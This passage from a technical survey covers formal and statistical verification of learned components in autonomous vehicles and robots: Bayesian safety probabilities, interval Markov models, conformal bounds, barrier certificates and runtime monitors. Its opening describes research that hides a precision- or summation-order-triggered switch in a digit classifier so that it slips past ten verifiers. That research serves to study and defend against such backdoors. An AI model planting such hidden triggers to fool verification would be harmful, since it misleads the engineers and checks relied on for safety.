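Szász and colleagues turned this kind of discrepancy into an attack. They hid a sum like the one above inside a network that classifies handwritten digits, and used its result as a switch. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran ten verifier configurations, including several that earlier work had presented as sound under floating-point arithmetic. All ten missed both the switch that responds to precision and the best-hidden switch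 that responds to the order of addition. The latter never fired in the eight hardware and software settings they tried, but it could fire in another.

The practical question is whether rounding matters in ordinary networks, which have no deliberately planted switches. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses one number, L, as an upper bound on how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is greater than Lε, no change of size ε can alter the answer. With a lead of 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 2.4, so the image passes. The certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic.

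On three normally trained image networks, Murray's search found no false certificates at the standard values of ε. False certificates did exist at values around a millionth, which are too small to matter. Murray then added a million to every output of the digit network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Mathematically, the two steps almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences between classes. The search now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates, and similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false ones.

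To fix this, Murray subtracts a proven bound on the rounding error from the lead. This rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It also reduced the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% for handwritten digits and from 46% to 19% for small colour photographs. Measuring the network's rounding in a high-precision run before deployment raised the share for photographs to 33%.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs on the vehicle. Manino and colleagues gave eight general software verifiers 912 such problems, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided.

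Rounding seems a small risk compared with fog or a wrong label if a car maker has trained the network itself and proved it safe with a margin. The risk is greater with a network from an outside supplier, because a proof about its published weights does not rule out hidden behaviour on the car's processor. Szász and colleagues suggest that bounds can be sound if the deployed computation is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. A manufacturer relying on a proof therefore has to fix those details and repeat the check when they change.

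### Safety as a probability over weights

In a Bayesian neural network, the property may hold for some of the possible weights and fail for others. The natural measure is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole input set:

P_safe = P(f(x; w) ∈ S for every x ∈ X), with w drawn from the posterior.

P_safe is the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe for every x in the set. Suppose ten networks are equally likely, and each fails on a different one of ten images. The probability of being safe on any given image is 90%, but P_safe is zero because no network is safe on all ten.

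A high P_safe does not guarantee that the averaged prediction is safe, or vice versa. If a pedestrian is 30 metres away and two equally likely networks predict 27 and 33, the average is right, but with an error limit of 2 metres both networks are unsafe and P_safe is zero. In the earlier steering example, going left or right around an obstacle is safe, but steering in the average direction hits it. If S is an interval and P_safe is 1, the average must also be safe, but a P_safe of 95% is not enough. If 95% of networks correctly predict 30 metres for the pedestrian and the other 5% predict 100, the average is 33.5, which is outside the 2-metre limit. Engineers should therefore verify whichever version the car uses, a sampled network or the average.

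Nobody can calculate P_safe exactly for a realistic network, but a verifier can find a lower bound using boxes of safe weights. A box assigns each weight a range. The verifier propagates the input and weight intervals through the network together, and if every possible output is safe, the whole box is safe. Adding the posterior probabilities of safe boxes that do not overlap gives the lower bound.

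Suppose one weight w multiplies a raw distance x between 28 and 30 metres, and the product must not exceed 33 metres. The posterior for w is normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Box for w | Range of outputs | Posterior probability | Running lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 26.6 to 31.5 m | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 29.4 to 33.0 m | 13.6% | 81.9% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 23.8 to 28.5 m | 15.7% | 97.6% |

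The true value is 97.7%, the probability that w is at most 1.10. The method becomes much harder with many weights. A box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean contains 95% of the probability for one weight, but only about 10⁻²⁰ of it for a thousand independent weights. Extending the box to four standard deviations raises the figure for a thousand weights to 94%, but the output intervals may then be too wide to prove anything.

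### Many steps, and unlimited time

A planner often applies a learned model repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend the box method to this case. They seek a lower bound on the probability that a vehicle reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe region.

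The calculation divides the safe states into small regions and works backwards from the goal, which has a value of 1. For each region one step earlier, it finds boxes of weights that send every state in the region to regions with known values. It then multiplies each box's probability by the lowest value reached and adds the results. If boxes with a total probability of 0.90 lead from region A to regions with values of at least 0.95, then A's value is at least 0.855 before accounting for noise. The calculation also multiplies by the probability that random noise stays within its assumed limits, which is 99% in each dimension. That factor is 0.98 per step in two dimensions and would be 0.78 in 25, so bounds can shrink quickly over long journeys.

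The 2021 experiments covered four planar navigation problems and two simulated locomotion problems, and included a car with a 25-dimensional state. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) also choose the controller to raise the bound. On their hardest benchmark, this more than quadrupled the number of certified states and more than tripled the average guaranteed probability, compared with a controller learned purely from data. In one navigation task, the guaranteed probability rose eight- to ninefold. They acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to the environments used to test the best reinforcement learning systems.

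Both versions draw new weights at every step, but the real vehicle's physics stay the same between steps. Suppose the model's uncertainty amounts to a drift of 0.1 metres per step, equally likely to be left or right. If the direction is redrawn at each step, the errors partly cancel, and the total drift after ten steps is typically about 0.3 metres. If the direction is unknown but stays fixed, the total is 1 metre. As with ten camera frames that share one error, treating a persistent error as new noise at each step can make the result look safer than it is.

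A per-step safety probability below 1 can't give a useful guarantee over unlimited time. At ten steps a second, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step fails about every 28 hours on average. A Bayesian network with normally distributed weights always has some chance of producing an extreme output. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) therefore find a box of weights around the posterior mean within which the system is always safe, and make the controller reject any weights sampled outside it.

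Their proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave and that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and one step later it is wx + d metres away, where the disturbance d is at most 0.2 metres in either direction. If w is between 0.4 and 0.6, a car within 0.5 metres of the centre stays within 0.5 metres, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. The same is true at every later step, so the car never reaches a lane edge 1 metre away. With w = 1.2, the car could be 0.8 metres from the centre after one step, and the proof would fail. If w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the controller needs to reject only about 5% of its samples.

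Invariant sets have complicated shapes in practice, so Lechner and colleagues train a second network to represent them. A verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, and the second network trains on that counterexample. This repeats until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. The 2026 competition included 12 similar checks on control problems with two to six state dimensions. α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six.

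Rejecting weights is legitimate here because the Bayesian network is the controller, and engineers may restrict what their own controller does. In the work of Wicker and colleagues, the Bayesian network models how the vehicle moves, so discarding weights that predict unsafe motion would only hide the possibility that the vehicle really moves that way. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the vehicle's dynamics are known exactly, which is a strong assumption for a car on a wet road.

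### "Every image of a pedestrian"

The hardest objection to network verification is that nobody can write a formula for "every image of a pedestrian", or for the true distance that belongs to each image, although an engineer can write one for "the distance error is below 2 metres". If a formula for the images and their true distances existed, the car could use it in place of the network. Faster verifiers would not answer this objection. ACAS Xu and the braking network at the start of this section avoid this problem because their inputs are already physical quantities.

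The most common approach is to verify a small region around each of many labelled images, for example all images that differ from the original by at most 1/255 of full brightness in every pixel. This rules out some real faults, and randomised smoothing offers a probabilistic version for larger networks. But such small regions don't cover ordinary changes in a scene, such as a pedestrian taking one step to the left, which changes many pixels by far more than 1/255. The share of test images that pass is also a sample statistic, so it depends on representative data as much as any other test result does.

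Regions defined by camera movement are more natural. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, a network must recognise an indoor object while the camera shifts or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted six. However, the movements are only roughly 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second. Covering one metre of travel in a single direction through a single scene would take about 50,000 such regions.

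Generative image models allow much larger regions. A generator is a network that produces an image from a few numbers, and joining it to the network under test replaces thousands of pixel inputs with those few numbers. In one competition benchmark, which is close to the running example, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the resulting image, and the property to prove is that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 cases, found counterexamples to 12 and left one open. The networks had up to 68 million weights, but the images were at most 64 by 64 pixels. Another benchmark joins a generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft, with the aircraft's position and heading as inputs. Nine verifiers settled all 60 of its cases.

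Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Four numbers cannot describe every variation in clothing, posture, shadow and rain, and no theorem guarantees that the generated images match what the camera would record. The generator may also show a vehicle at the wrong distance. A counterexample might then result from the generator's error, and a proof might mean only that two networks trained together make the same error. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but only on a sample.

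Engineers can leave images out of the proof by using a contract that limits the network's perception error. The contract might require that whenever a pedestrian is within 60 metres in dry daylight, the network detects the pedestrian and reports the distance to within 2 metres. The engineers then prove that the rest of the car is safe for every error the contract allows. At 15 m/s the car needs 23.6 metres to stop, and it travels 1.5 metres between images taken ten times a second. If it brakes whenever the reported distance is 27.1 metres or less, it will stop before reaching a stationary pedestrian first detected beyond that distance, because 23.6 + 2 + 1.5 = 27.1. The proof still holds if the camera network is replaced by another that meets the same contract.

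Testers can then use measurements to check whether the network meets the contract. People can label pedestrians and lidar can measure their distance, so testers can recognise a violation without a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. But 1,500 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about 0.2% of encounters like those tested. A contract that holds with some probability supports only a probabilistic guarantee for the whole car, and this contract gives no guarantee in fog.

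The contract seems the most useful of the three replies for a safety case, because it separates what engineers have proved from what they have only measured. Its weakness is that most of the danger lies in the measured part. For example, a tight limit on distance error does not help if testers count only the pedestrians that the network detected, because a missed pedestrian has no reported distance to check.

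## Verifying a whole system when its model was learned from data

A proof that relies on a perception contract has to deal with two kinds of doubt. The car may fail by chance on a particular run, and the test data may have been misleading about how often it fails. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep the two apart in a nested claim:

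P_data[P_run(the system is safe) ≥ 1 − β] ≥ 1 − α.

With confidence 1 − α over the sampling of the data, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β on each run. The outer probability, 1 − α, describes the test procedure, as with any confidence interval, and the inner one, 1 − β, describes the system's behaviour.

### Why the two numbers stay separate

Suppose α is 5% and β is 1%. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.99 gives 94%, a valid lower bound on the probability that one run is safe, averaged over all the test campaigns engineers might have carried out. But the other 6% is not a failure rate. If the data were representative, 1,000 runs produce at most ten failures on average, not 60. If the data were misleading, the claim does not limit the number of failures, and the excess failures affect every car in the fleet.

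More data can reduce α, or tighten the bound β for the same α. But β can never fall below the system's true failure rate, and lowering that rate requires improving the system.

### A clean record over 20 steps

Take one state of the running example, with the car at 15 m/s and the pedestrian 30 to 32 metres ahead. If the network detects the pedestrian in 1,000 independent trials without a miss, the failure-free formula limits the miss rate per step, with 95% confidence, to

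1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.30%.

Suppose an encounter lasts 20 steps, or two seconds at ten images a second, and any miss counts as a failure. If the same limit applies at every step, the risk is at most

1 − (1 − 0.0030)²⁰ = 5.8%.

In reality the car passes through many states. Suppose engineers define 100 of them and run 1,000 clean trials in each. To be 95% confident in all 100 limits at once, they can allow each a 0.05/100 = 0.0005 chance of being wrong. The limit per step then rises to 1 − 0.0005^(1/1000) = 0.76%, and the limit on the 20-step risk rises to 14%, which is a weak guarantee for 100,000 trials without a miss. Reducing the 20-step limit to 1% would take about 15,000 clean trials per state, or 1.5 million altogether.

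Dependence between steps hardly changes the single-state figure, because adding 20 risks of 0.30% gives 6.0%. Dependence matters far more when a collision requires several misses in a row, because one miss makes the next more likely. A model in which the next step depends only on the current state therefore needs separate states for "detected in the last image" and "missed in the last image".

### Interval Markov decision processes

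An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition. The actual probabilities must lie within these limits and add up to 1. Peper and colleagues calculate the limits from counts, using Clopper-Pearson intervals.

Suppose engineers run 100 trials from one state and record what happens next in each. For simplicity, each interval below has 95% confidence, with no correction for the number of intervals.

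| Next state | Trials | Interval | Chance of avoiding a collision from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in time | 90 | 82.4–95.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Braking late | 8 | 3.5–15.2% | 90% | 10.6% |
| Not braking | 2 | 0.2–7.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

A model checker is a program that calculates the probability that such a model satisfies a property. To find the worst case, it first gives each possible next state its lower limit, which uses up 86.1% of the probability. It then adds the remaining 13.9% to the most dangerous state until that state reaches its upper limit, and gives the rest to the next most dangerous. The chance of avoiding a collision is then 91.9%, compared with 97.2% from the raw frequencies and 99.3% in the best case. Repeating the calculation backwards from the last step gives limits for a whole run.

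Engineers write the property in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "within five seconds". This gives an exact meaning to a requirement such as "whenever a pedestrian is in the road, the car stops within five seconds".

The analysis can assume a different worst-case probability each time a run returns to the same state, although the real probability is fixed. This makes the limit more pessimistic than necessary but never too optimistic. Redrawing a Bayesian neural network's weights at every step is riskier, because errors that should persist throughout a run can average out.

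The result applies to the real system only if the finite model is a sound abstraction, meaning the real system's transition probabilities lie within the model's limits. Four recent methods either meet this condition in different ways or avoid using a finite model.

### Abstraction from Gaussian process regression

Jackson and colleagues verify systems whose dynamics are unknown. They fit Gaussian processes to recorded movements and divide the space of possible states into cells. The posterior mean predicts where the points in each cell will go next. A bound on the regression error that holds for all inputs at once limits how far the real destinations can be from the predicted ones.

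In a one-dimensional example, suppose the regression error exceeds 0.3 units with a probability of at most 0.1%. If all the predicted destinations are at least 0.3 units away from a target cell, the probability of moving to that cell is between 0 and 0.1%. If they are all inside the cell and at least 0.3 units from its edge, the probability is between 99.9% and 100%. If they fall on both sides of the edge, the interval is 0 to 100%, and engineers need smaller cells.

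The tests used simulated two-dimensional systems. One requirement was to reach a target region before entering an obstacle, with a probability of at least 95%. The method sorts the starting cells into those that satisfy the requirement, those that violate it and those it cannot classify. With 100 measurements, it could classify some cells. With 500 and then 2,000, the unclassified area shrank towards the result for known dynamics. Even with known dynamics, some cells remained unclassified because of their size.

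These systems have noisy measurements but no random disturbances, so a system with only one possible action does the same thing every time it starts from the same point. The transition probabilities therefore represent uncertainty about the regression. A 95% result means there was up to a 5% chance of getting data so misleading that every run from that point might fail. Reading it as an ordinary failure rate, with up to five runs in 100 failing, merges the two numbers in the nested claim. The guarantee also depends on the norm limit B being correct.

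### Interval models of camera-based perception

Peper and colleagues assume that the controller and the vehicle's motion are known, and learn only how the perception system errs. They divide the true states and the estimates into cells and count how often each true state leads to each estimate. They then calculate where the controller would send the vehicle for each pair of true state and estimate.

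The first test system is a simulated agent that must come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The data consisted of 200 estimates for each of 576 cells. In one comparison, the model gave a guaranteed lower bound of 58% on the probability of success, while the simulated agent succeeded in every run. In a separate test, reducing the cells' width from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the bound from 3.6% to 69.5%.

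The second system is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images, and the data contained 100 observations for each of 1,008 cells. The model gave a guaranteed 99.91% probability of reaching the top within 200 steps from the two starting states named in the paper. In both states, the car was already moving at nearly full speed and was only a few steps from the top, so the result provides little evidence about the harder part of the task, starting from the bottom.

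Two details of the published algorithm weaken the guarantee. It divides α among the possible estimates within a state, but not among the states. With α at 5% and 1,008 states, up to about 50 states could be expected to have a faulty interval. Dividing α among the states as well would fix this but widen the intervals, as in the 100-state calculation above. The algorithm also computes the vehicle's next position only from the corners of each cell, so it can miss a different action that a neural controller may choose in the middle. In the tests, the model included every observed trajectory, which is reassuring but does not prove that it includes every possible one.

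### A Bayesian check in a new environment

The interval model describes only the environment where engineers collected the data. To check whether it applies elsewhere, Peper and colleagues collect new data and combine the new counts with a uniform prior to calculate a posterior distribution for the perception probabilities in each state. They draw many samples from the posterior and record the share that falls inside the original intervals. A share of 78% means that, given the prior and the new data, there is a 78% probability that the original intervals are valid for that state.

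Their second theorem extends the safety guarantee to the new environment with confidence 1 − γ, provided that the interval model contains the new system in every state at once with probability at least 1 − γ. In their experiments, however, they report the median of the probabilities for the individual states.

The probability that all the intervals are valid can be far lower than the median probability for a single state. Suppose the new data cover 100 states and the median is 78%, so that 50 states have at most 78%. Because the method treats the states' posteriors as independent, the probability that all the intervals are valid is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about four in a million. Even the minimum over the states, which the paper describes as a conservative choice, is only an upper limit on this joint probability.

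The method uses the median because some states have few new observations, so their probabilities are low even if the environment has not changed, and a minimum would mostly reflect missing data. The median also separated the test environments perfectly, with four datasets from the original environment scoring between 65% and 78% and all ten from shifted environments scoring zero. But the shifts were large enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100% to 51% or less. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments were inside or outside the model.

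The median is therefore a useful warning score for large shifts, but it cannot be used as the theorem's confidence. The theorem's condition is also stricter than safety requires, since a faulty interval in a state the vehicle rarely visits may do no harm. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating future checks on the states that matter most to the verified result, which could bring the condition closer to what safety requires.

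### Conformal bounds and reachable sets

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the perception error, then calculates every state the system could reach with errors inside that bound. This avoids estimating transition probabilities.

Their main idea is that perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how much time has passed. They divide the state space into regions and record the largest error in each region during each calibration run. Each region gets its own conformal bound and a share of the permitted failure probability. If the total permitted probability is 5% and seven regions share it equally, each gets about 0.7%, which requires at least 139 calibration runs. A search algorithm chooses the regions and can also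 divide the 5% unequally.

The second stage, called reachability analysis, begins with the set of all permitted starting states. At each step, it applies the known equations of motion with every error that the bounds allow and encloses the results in a new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run whose errors stay within the bounds is safe.

The mountain car test used 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps with blurred images: 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than the best ones from a method whose bounds depended on time. The bounds held for 95.2% of test runs, compared with 94.2% for the time-based method. Verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method. The calibration images were blurred too, so the test does not show what would happen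 if the blur appeared only after calibration.

The other system was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to turn a corner. The best verified distance from the walls was 21.1 cm, compared with 20.0 cm for the time-based method, and both methods took around 200 hours to verify five seconds of driving. The analysis spent much of that time on branching, because the controller always steers fully left or fully right and the analysis must follow both options whenever the error bounds allow either. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches by enclosing them in one larger set.

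| Maximum number of branches | Verified distance from walls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

The final 95% guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new runs, as is usual in conformal prediction. With 1,500 calibration runs, the probability for a particular calibration set differs from 95% by only about half a percentage point in either direction. The assumption of known motion is more restrictive. The racing car's equations leave out slipping, so the proof would not hold for a car on a wet road.

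### Event rates on an underwater robot

Some robots have to update their models during a mission. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) considers an underwater robot that inspects and cleans the chains anchoring floating wind turbines. The model uses rates per unit of time instead of probabilities per step, because cleaning can succeed, fail or cause serious damage at any moment.

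For events that happen regularly, such as a failed cleaning attempt, experts supply a range for the expected rate λ₀ and a range for t₀, the amount of observation time that their opinion is worth. After n events in time t, the posterior mean rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t).

Suppose λ₀ is between 0.01 and 0.02 failures per hour, t₀ is between 10 and 20 hours, and the robot fails once in 5 hours. The posterior mean then lies between (0.2 + 1)/25 = 0.048 and (0.2 + 1)/15 = 0.08 per hour.

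For events that have never happened, such as catastrophic damage, experts state only the probability that the rate lies in each of several ranges. The method then finds the lowest and highest posterior mean rates that any prior consistent with those probabilities could give. This extends conservative Bayesian inference, which the same lead author applied to road testing, by adding a lower limit to the upper one.

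In the simulated mission, the experts' prior gives about a 98% probability that the damage rate is below roughly one in ten million per unit of time, and sets no upper limit for the remaining 2%. That 2% largely determines the upper end of the range. After 10 units of time without damage, the upper end is still about 0.00075, thousands of times higher than one in ten million.

The robot had to inspect six chains while keeping the probability of mission failure at or below 5% and staying within its energy supply. Before each cleaning attempt, it calculated ranges for failure probability and energy use under every remaining plan, then chose a permitted plan that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, all eight plans were permitted at first, seven after one failed attempt, and five after a second. The third attempt succeeded.

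Zhao and colleagues prove only that their ranges contain the posterior mean for every permitted prior, although they describe the ranges as robust in the sense of containing the true rates. In the cleaning example, one permitted prior gives a posterior mean of 0.08 per hour with a standard deviation of 0.07, which is far more uncertainty than the range from 0.048 to 0.08 suggests. The ranges are therefore not credible intervals, and the mission's 5% limit has no stated confidence. The single simulated mission shows how new evidence can change a robot's plan, but not how often the limit would hold in practice.

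### Barrier certificates and scenario bounds

A barrier certificate can prove safety without dividing the state space into cells. It is a function B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN, where x₀ is the starting state.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and the lane edge is 1 metre from the centre. At each step the controller halves the offset, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres is added. With B(x) = x², the expected value of B rises by at most 0.05² = 0.0025 per step. If the car starts 0.1 metres from the centre, its risk of leaving the lane within 20 steps is at most 0.01 + 20 × 0.0025 = 6%. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution, B(x) = x⁴ gives a tighter bound of 0.055%.

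The difficulty is finding a good function. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that if engineers cannot find one, they can draw no conclusion about safety. When the dynamics are unknown, engineers can check the conditions on recorded data, but they then need a way to extend the result to states and disturbances outside the data.

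Scenario bounds are one way to do this. Engineers choose a design that satisfies a requirement in all recorded cases, and the bound limits the probability that it fails in a new case. The limit depends on how many numbers they could adjust, because a more flexible design can fit the recorded cases by chance. For convex problems, 1,000 cases and one adjustable number give a limit of 0.30% with 95% confidence, the same as for 1,000 trials without a failure. With five adjustable numbers, it is about 0.9%. As in conformal prediction, the new case must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

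### The cost of extra dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state. With 20 cells along each dimension, a two-dimensional state needs 400 cells, a four-dimensional state needs 160,000 and a six-dimensional state needs 64 million. In the largest test by Jackson and colleagues, a two-dimensional system with 16,384 cells took 91.2 hours to verify. A third dimension at the same resolution would multiply the number of cells by 128, so verification would take about 16 months even if the time per cell stayed the same. The state of a realistic driving scene needs to include the position, speed and direction of every nearby road user.

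Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the number of transition intervals by estimating each coordinate's next value separately. In a four-dimensional model with 20 cells along each axis, an ordinary interval MDP may need up to 160,000 intervals for every state and action, while a factored one needs only 80 (4 × 20). With fewer intervals, each can have a larger share of α, so the same data give tighter limits.

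In tests on simulated systems that included a pendulum, a simple steered vehicle and a four-dimensional robot, factored models raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points over a leading ordinary method. They also cut memory use by a factor of up to 23 and were consistently faster to build. However, the four-dimensional example still has 160,000 starting cells, so the method only postpones the exponential growth.

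The method also assumes that random disturbances to different coordinates are independent, and that engineers know a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change between nearby states. The first assumption can easily fail on the road, where a patch of ice can affect a car's speed, heading and sideways position at the same time. A change of coordinates can sometimes restore independence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

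*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending guarantees of this kind to AI in general. Its approach has three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. These match the interval MDP, the temporal-logic property and the model checker in the methods above. Alessandro Abate co-wrote this proposal and both 2026 papers on data-driven verification discussed above.

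Proofs are attractive because they can cover situations nobody has tested, including ones where a capable system might behave differently than it did in tests. The verifier also does not need to understand everything inside the AI, because it could check each proposed action or plan instead. A simpler controller could take over when no proof is available.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. He thinks researchers can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of the world over a short period. He also argues that people would have to keep inspecting the physical system, because a proof cannot show that the machine still matches its description. Supporters recognise the modelling problem too. Seshia, another author of the proposal, had already listed modelling the environment as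 the first of five challenges in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, written with Sadigh and Sastry.

Proof has become much less of an obstacle since 2024. AI systems have proved major open conjectures, and computer proof checkers have fully confirmed some of those proofs. The same ability could help engineers find better barrier certificates, as with the change from x² to x⁴, or prove that a car's software matches its design. It could also expose mistakes in safety arguments; for example, a proof checker would reject an argument that used the median over states where the theorem requires all of them.

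But a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that a premise is true, such as the claim that a camera misses at most 0.30% of pedestrians on a particular road. That figure came from 1,000 trials, and reducing it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a miss or some further assumption about the camera. AI could also help by designing more informative experiments and building better simulators, but someone would still have to compare the results with the real world.

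Supporters can reply that a world model need not be complete. It can use wide intervals where knowledge is poor and omit whatever does not affect the specification, and the system can switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. This reply works well for a system with a narrow task and measurable inputs and outputs, such as a braking controller, but is much less convincing for a general AI system that gives advice, writes software and negotiates with people. Nobody has a list of the states such a system can bring about or a way to measure which are harmful, and intervals wide enough to cover that ignorance would usually include both harmful and harmless states. The verified examples above are far smaller, and even their proofs covered only a few seconds of driving by a model car with known equations of motion. On this evidence, Dickson is right about general AI for now,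 but the proposal remains a reasonable goal for machines with limited tasks.

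## Recognising at run time that a model no longer holds, and acting on it

A safety proof for a car applies only while the road, the sensors and the people nearby behave as the proof assumes. A runtime monitor checks these assumptions during operation and warns when one appears to have failed. The warning helps only if a safer action is available and the vehicle still has time to take it.

### A belief about how far to trust a model

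A robot can treat the reliability of its own model as one more unknown quantity and estimate it from experience. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this for a robot that predicts where a person will walk. Their model gives each possible step u from position x a value Q(x, u), which is higher for steps that lead more directly to the person's presumed goal. The probability of a step is

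P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)),

where the sum covers every possible step u′. When β is 0, all steps are equally likely and the prediction spreads out in every direction. When β is large, the person almost always takes the step with the highest value, so the prediction is narrow.

Many researchers call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model, because someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but the robot's model does not include the coffee. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule whenever the person moves.

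Suppose there are two possible steps whose values differ by 1, and β is either 0.1 or 3, with equal probability. The person takes the lower-valued step with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 47.5% if β is 0.1, and 1/(1 + e³) = 4.7% if β is 3. After one such step, the probability that β is 3 falls to

0.047/(0.047 + 0.475) = 9%.

| Unpredicted steps so far | Probability that β = 3 | Forecast probability of another |
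|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 1 | 9% | 44% |
| 2 | 1% | 47% |

Confidence in the model returns more slowly than it falls. A step that fits the model is only 1.8 times as likely with β = 3 as with β = 0.1, so after two surprises it takes eight fitting steps in a row to bring the probability of β = 3 back above 50%. The full method also moves the probabilities slightly closer together between steps, so that old observations gradually count for less.

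A low β spreads the forecast only over the steps in the model. Fisac and colleagues assume that a person either stands still or walks at about 1 m/s, and they adjust the walking speed to recent measurements. Someone who suddenly broke into a run could therefore move outside even the widest forecast.

### A quadcopter, a walker and a 1% limit

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated four-rotor drone that had to cross the same space. One version of the drone updated β, while two others fixed it at 0.05 (little trust in the model) or 10 (strong trust).

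When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the updating version almost always kept a safe distance, stayed farther from people than the other two and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the updating version reached its own goal several seconds sooner while keeping a similar distance from people. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person. In the replayed tests, the recorded people could not react to the drone.

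The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It treats the highest probability at any single point as the risk of the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. A path with 20 points at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 18%, depending on how much the possible collisions at different points overlap. Frequent replanning helps because the drone can change course before it reaches the later points, but the 1% threshold still does not limit the risk of the whole flight.

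The accompanying safety certificate includes a worst-case bound on how far disturbances such as wind can push the drone off its planned path. Its treatment of the person is only probabilistic and depends on the walking model, the chosen values of β and the assumption that the person does not react to the drone.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made such forecasts much faster. They represent a person's possible futures as 8,192 particles and move them all in parallel on a graphics processor. In a timing test with one person and ten future steps, a forecast took 0.008 seconds. On an ordinary processor, plain Python took 300 times as long, but compiled code took only about 29 times as long.

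With a real wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, the system made 45 forecasts a second for two people and 11 for five. The robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and the people's behaviour. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, a reaction the model does not account for.

Two design choices made this robot less cautious. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free space and the robot barely moved, so the researchers excluded fast steps from the forecasts for anyone standing still. And when one of the two planners they tested found no collision-free path, the robot continued on its previous one. Without a safe response in such cases, even a suitably uncertain forecast does not protect people.

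### Unfamiliar images and false alarms

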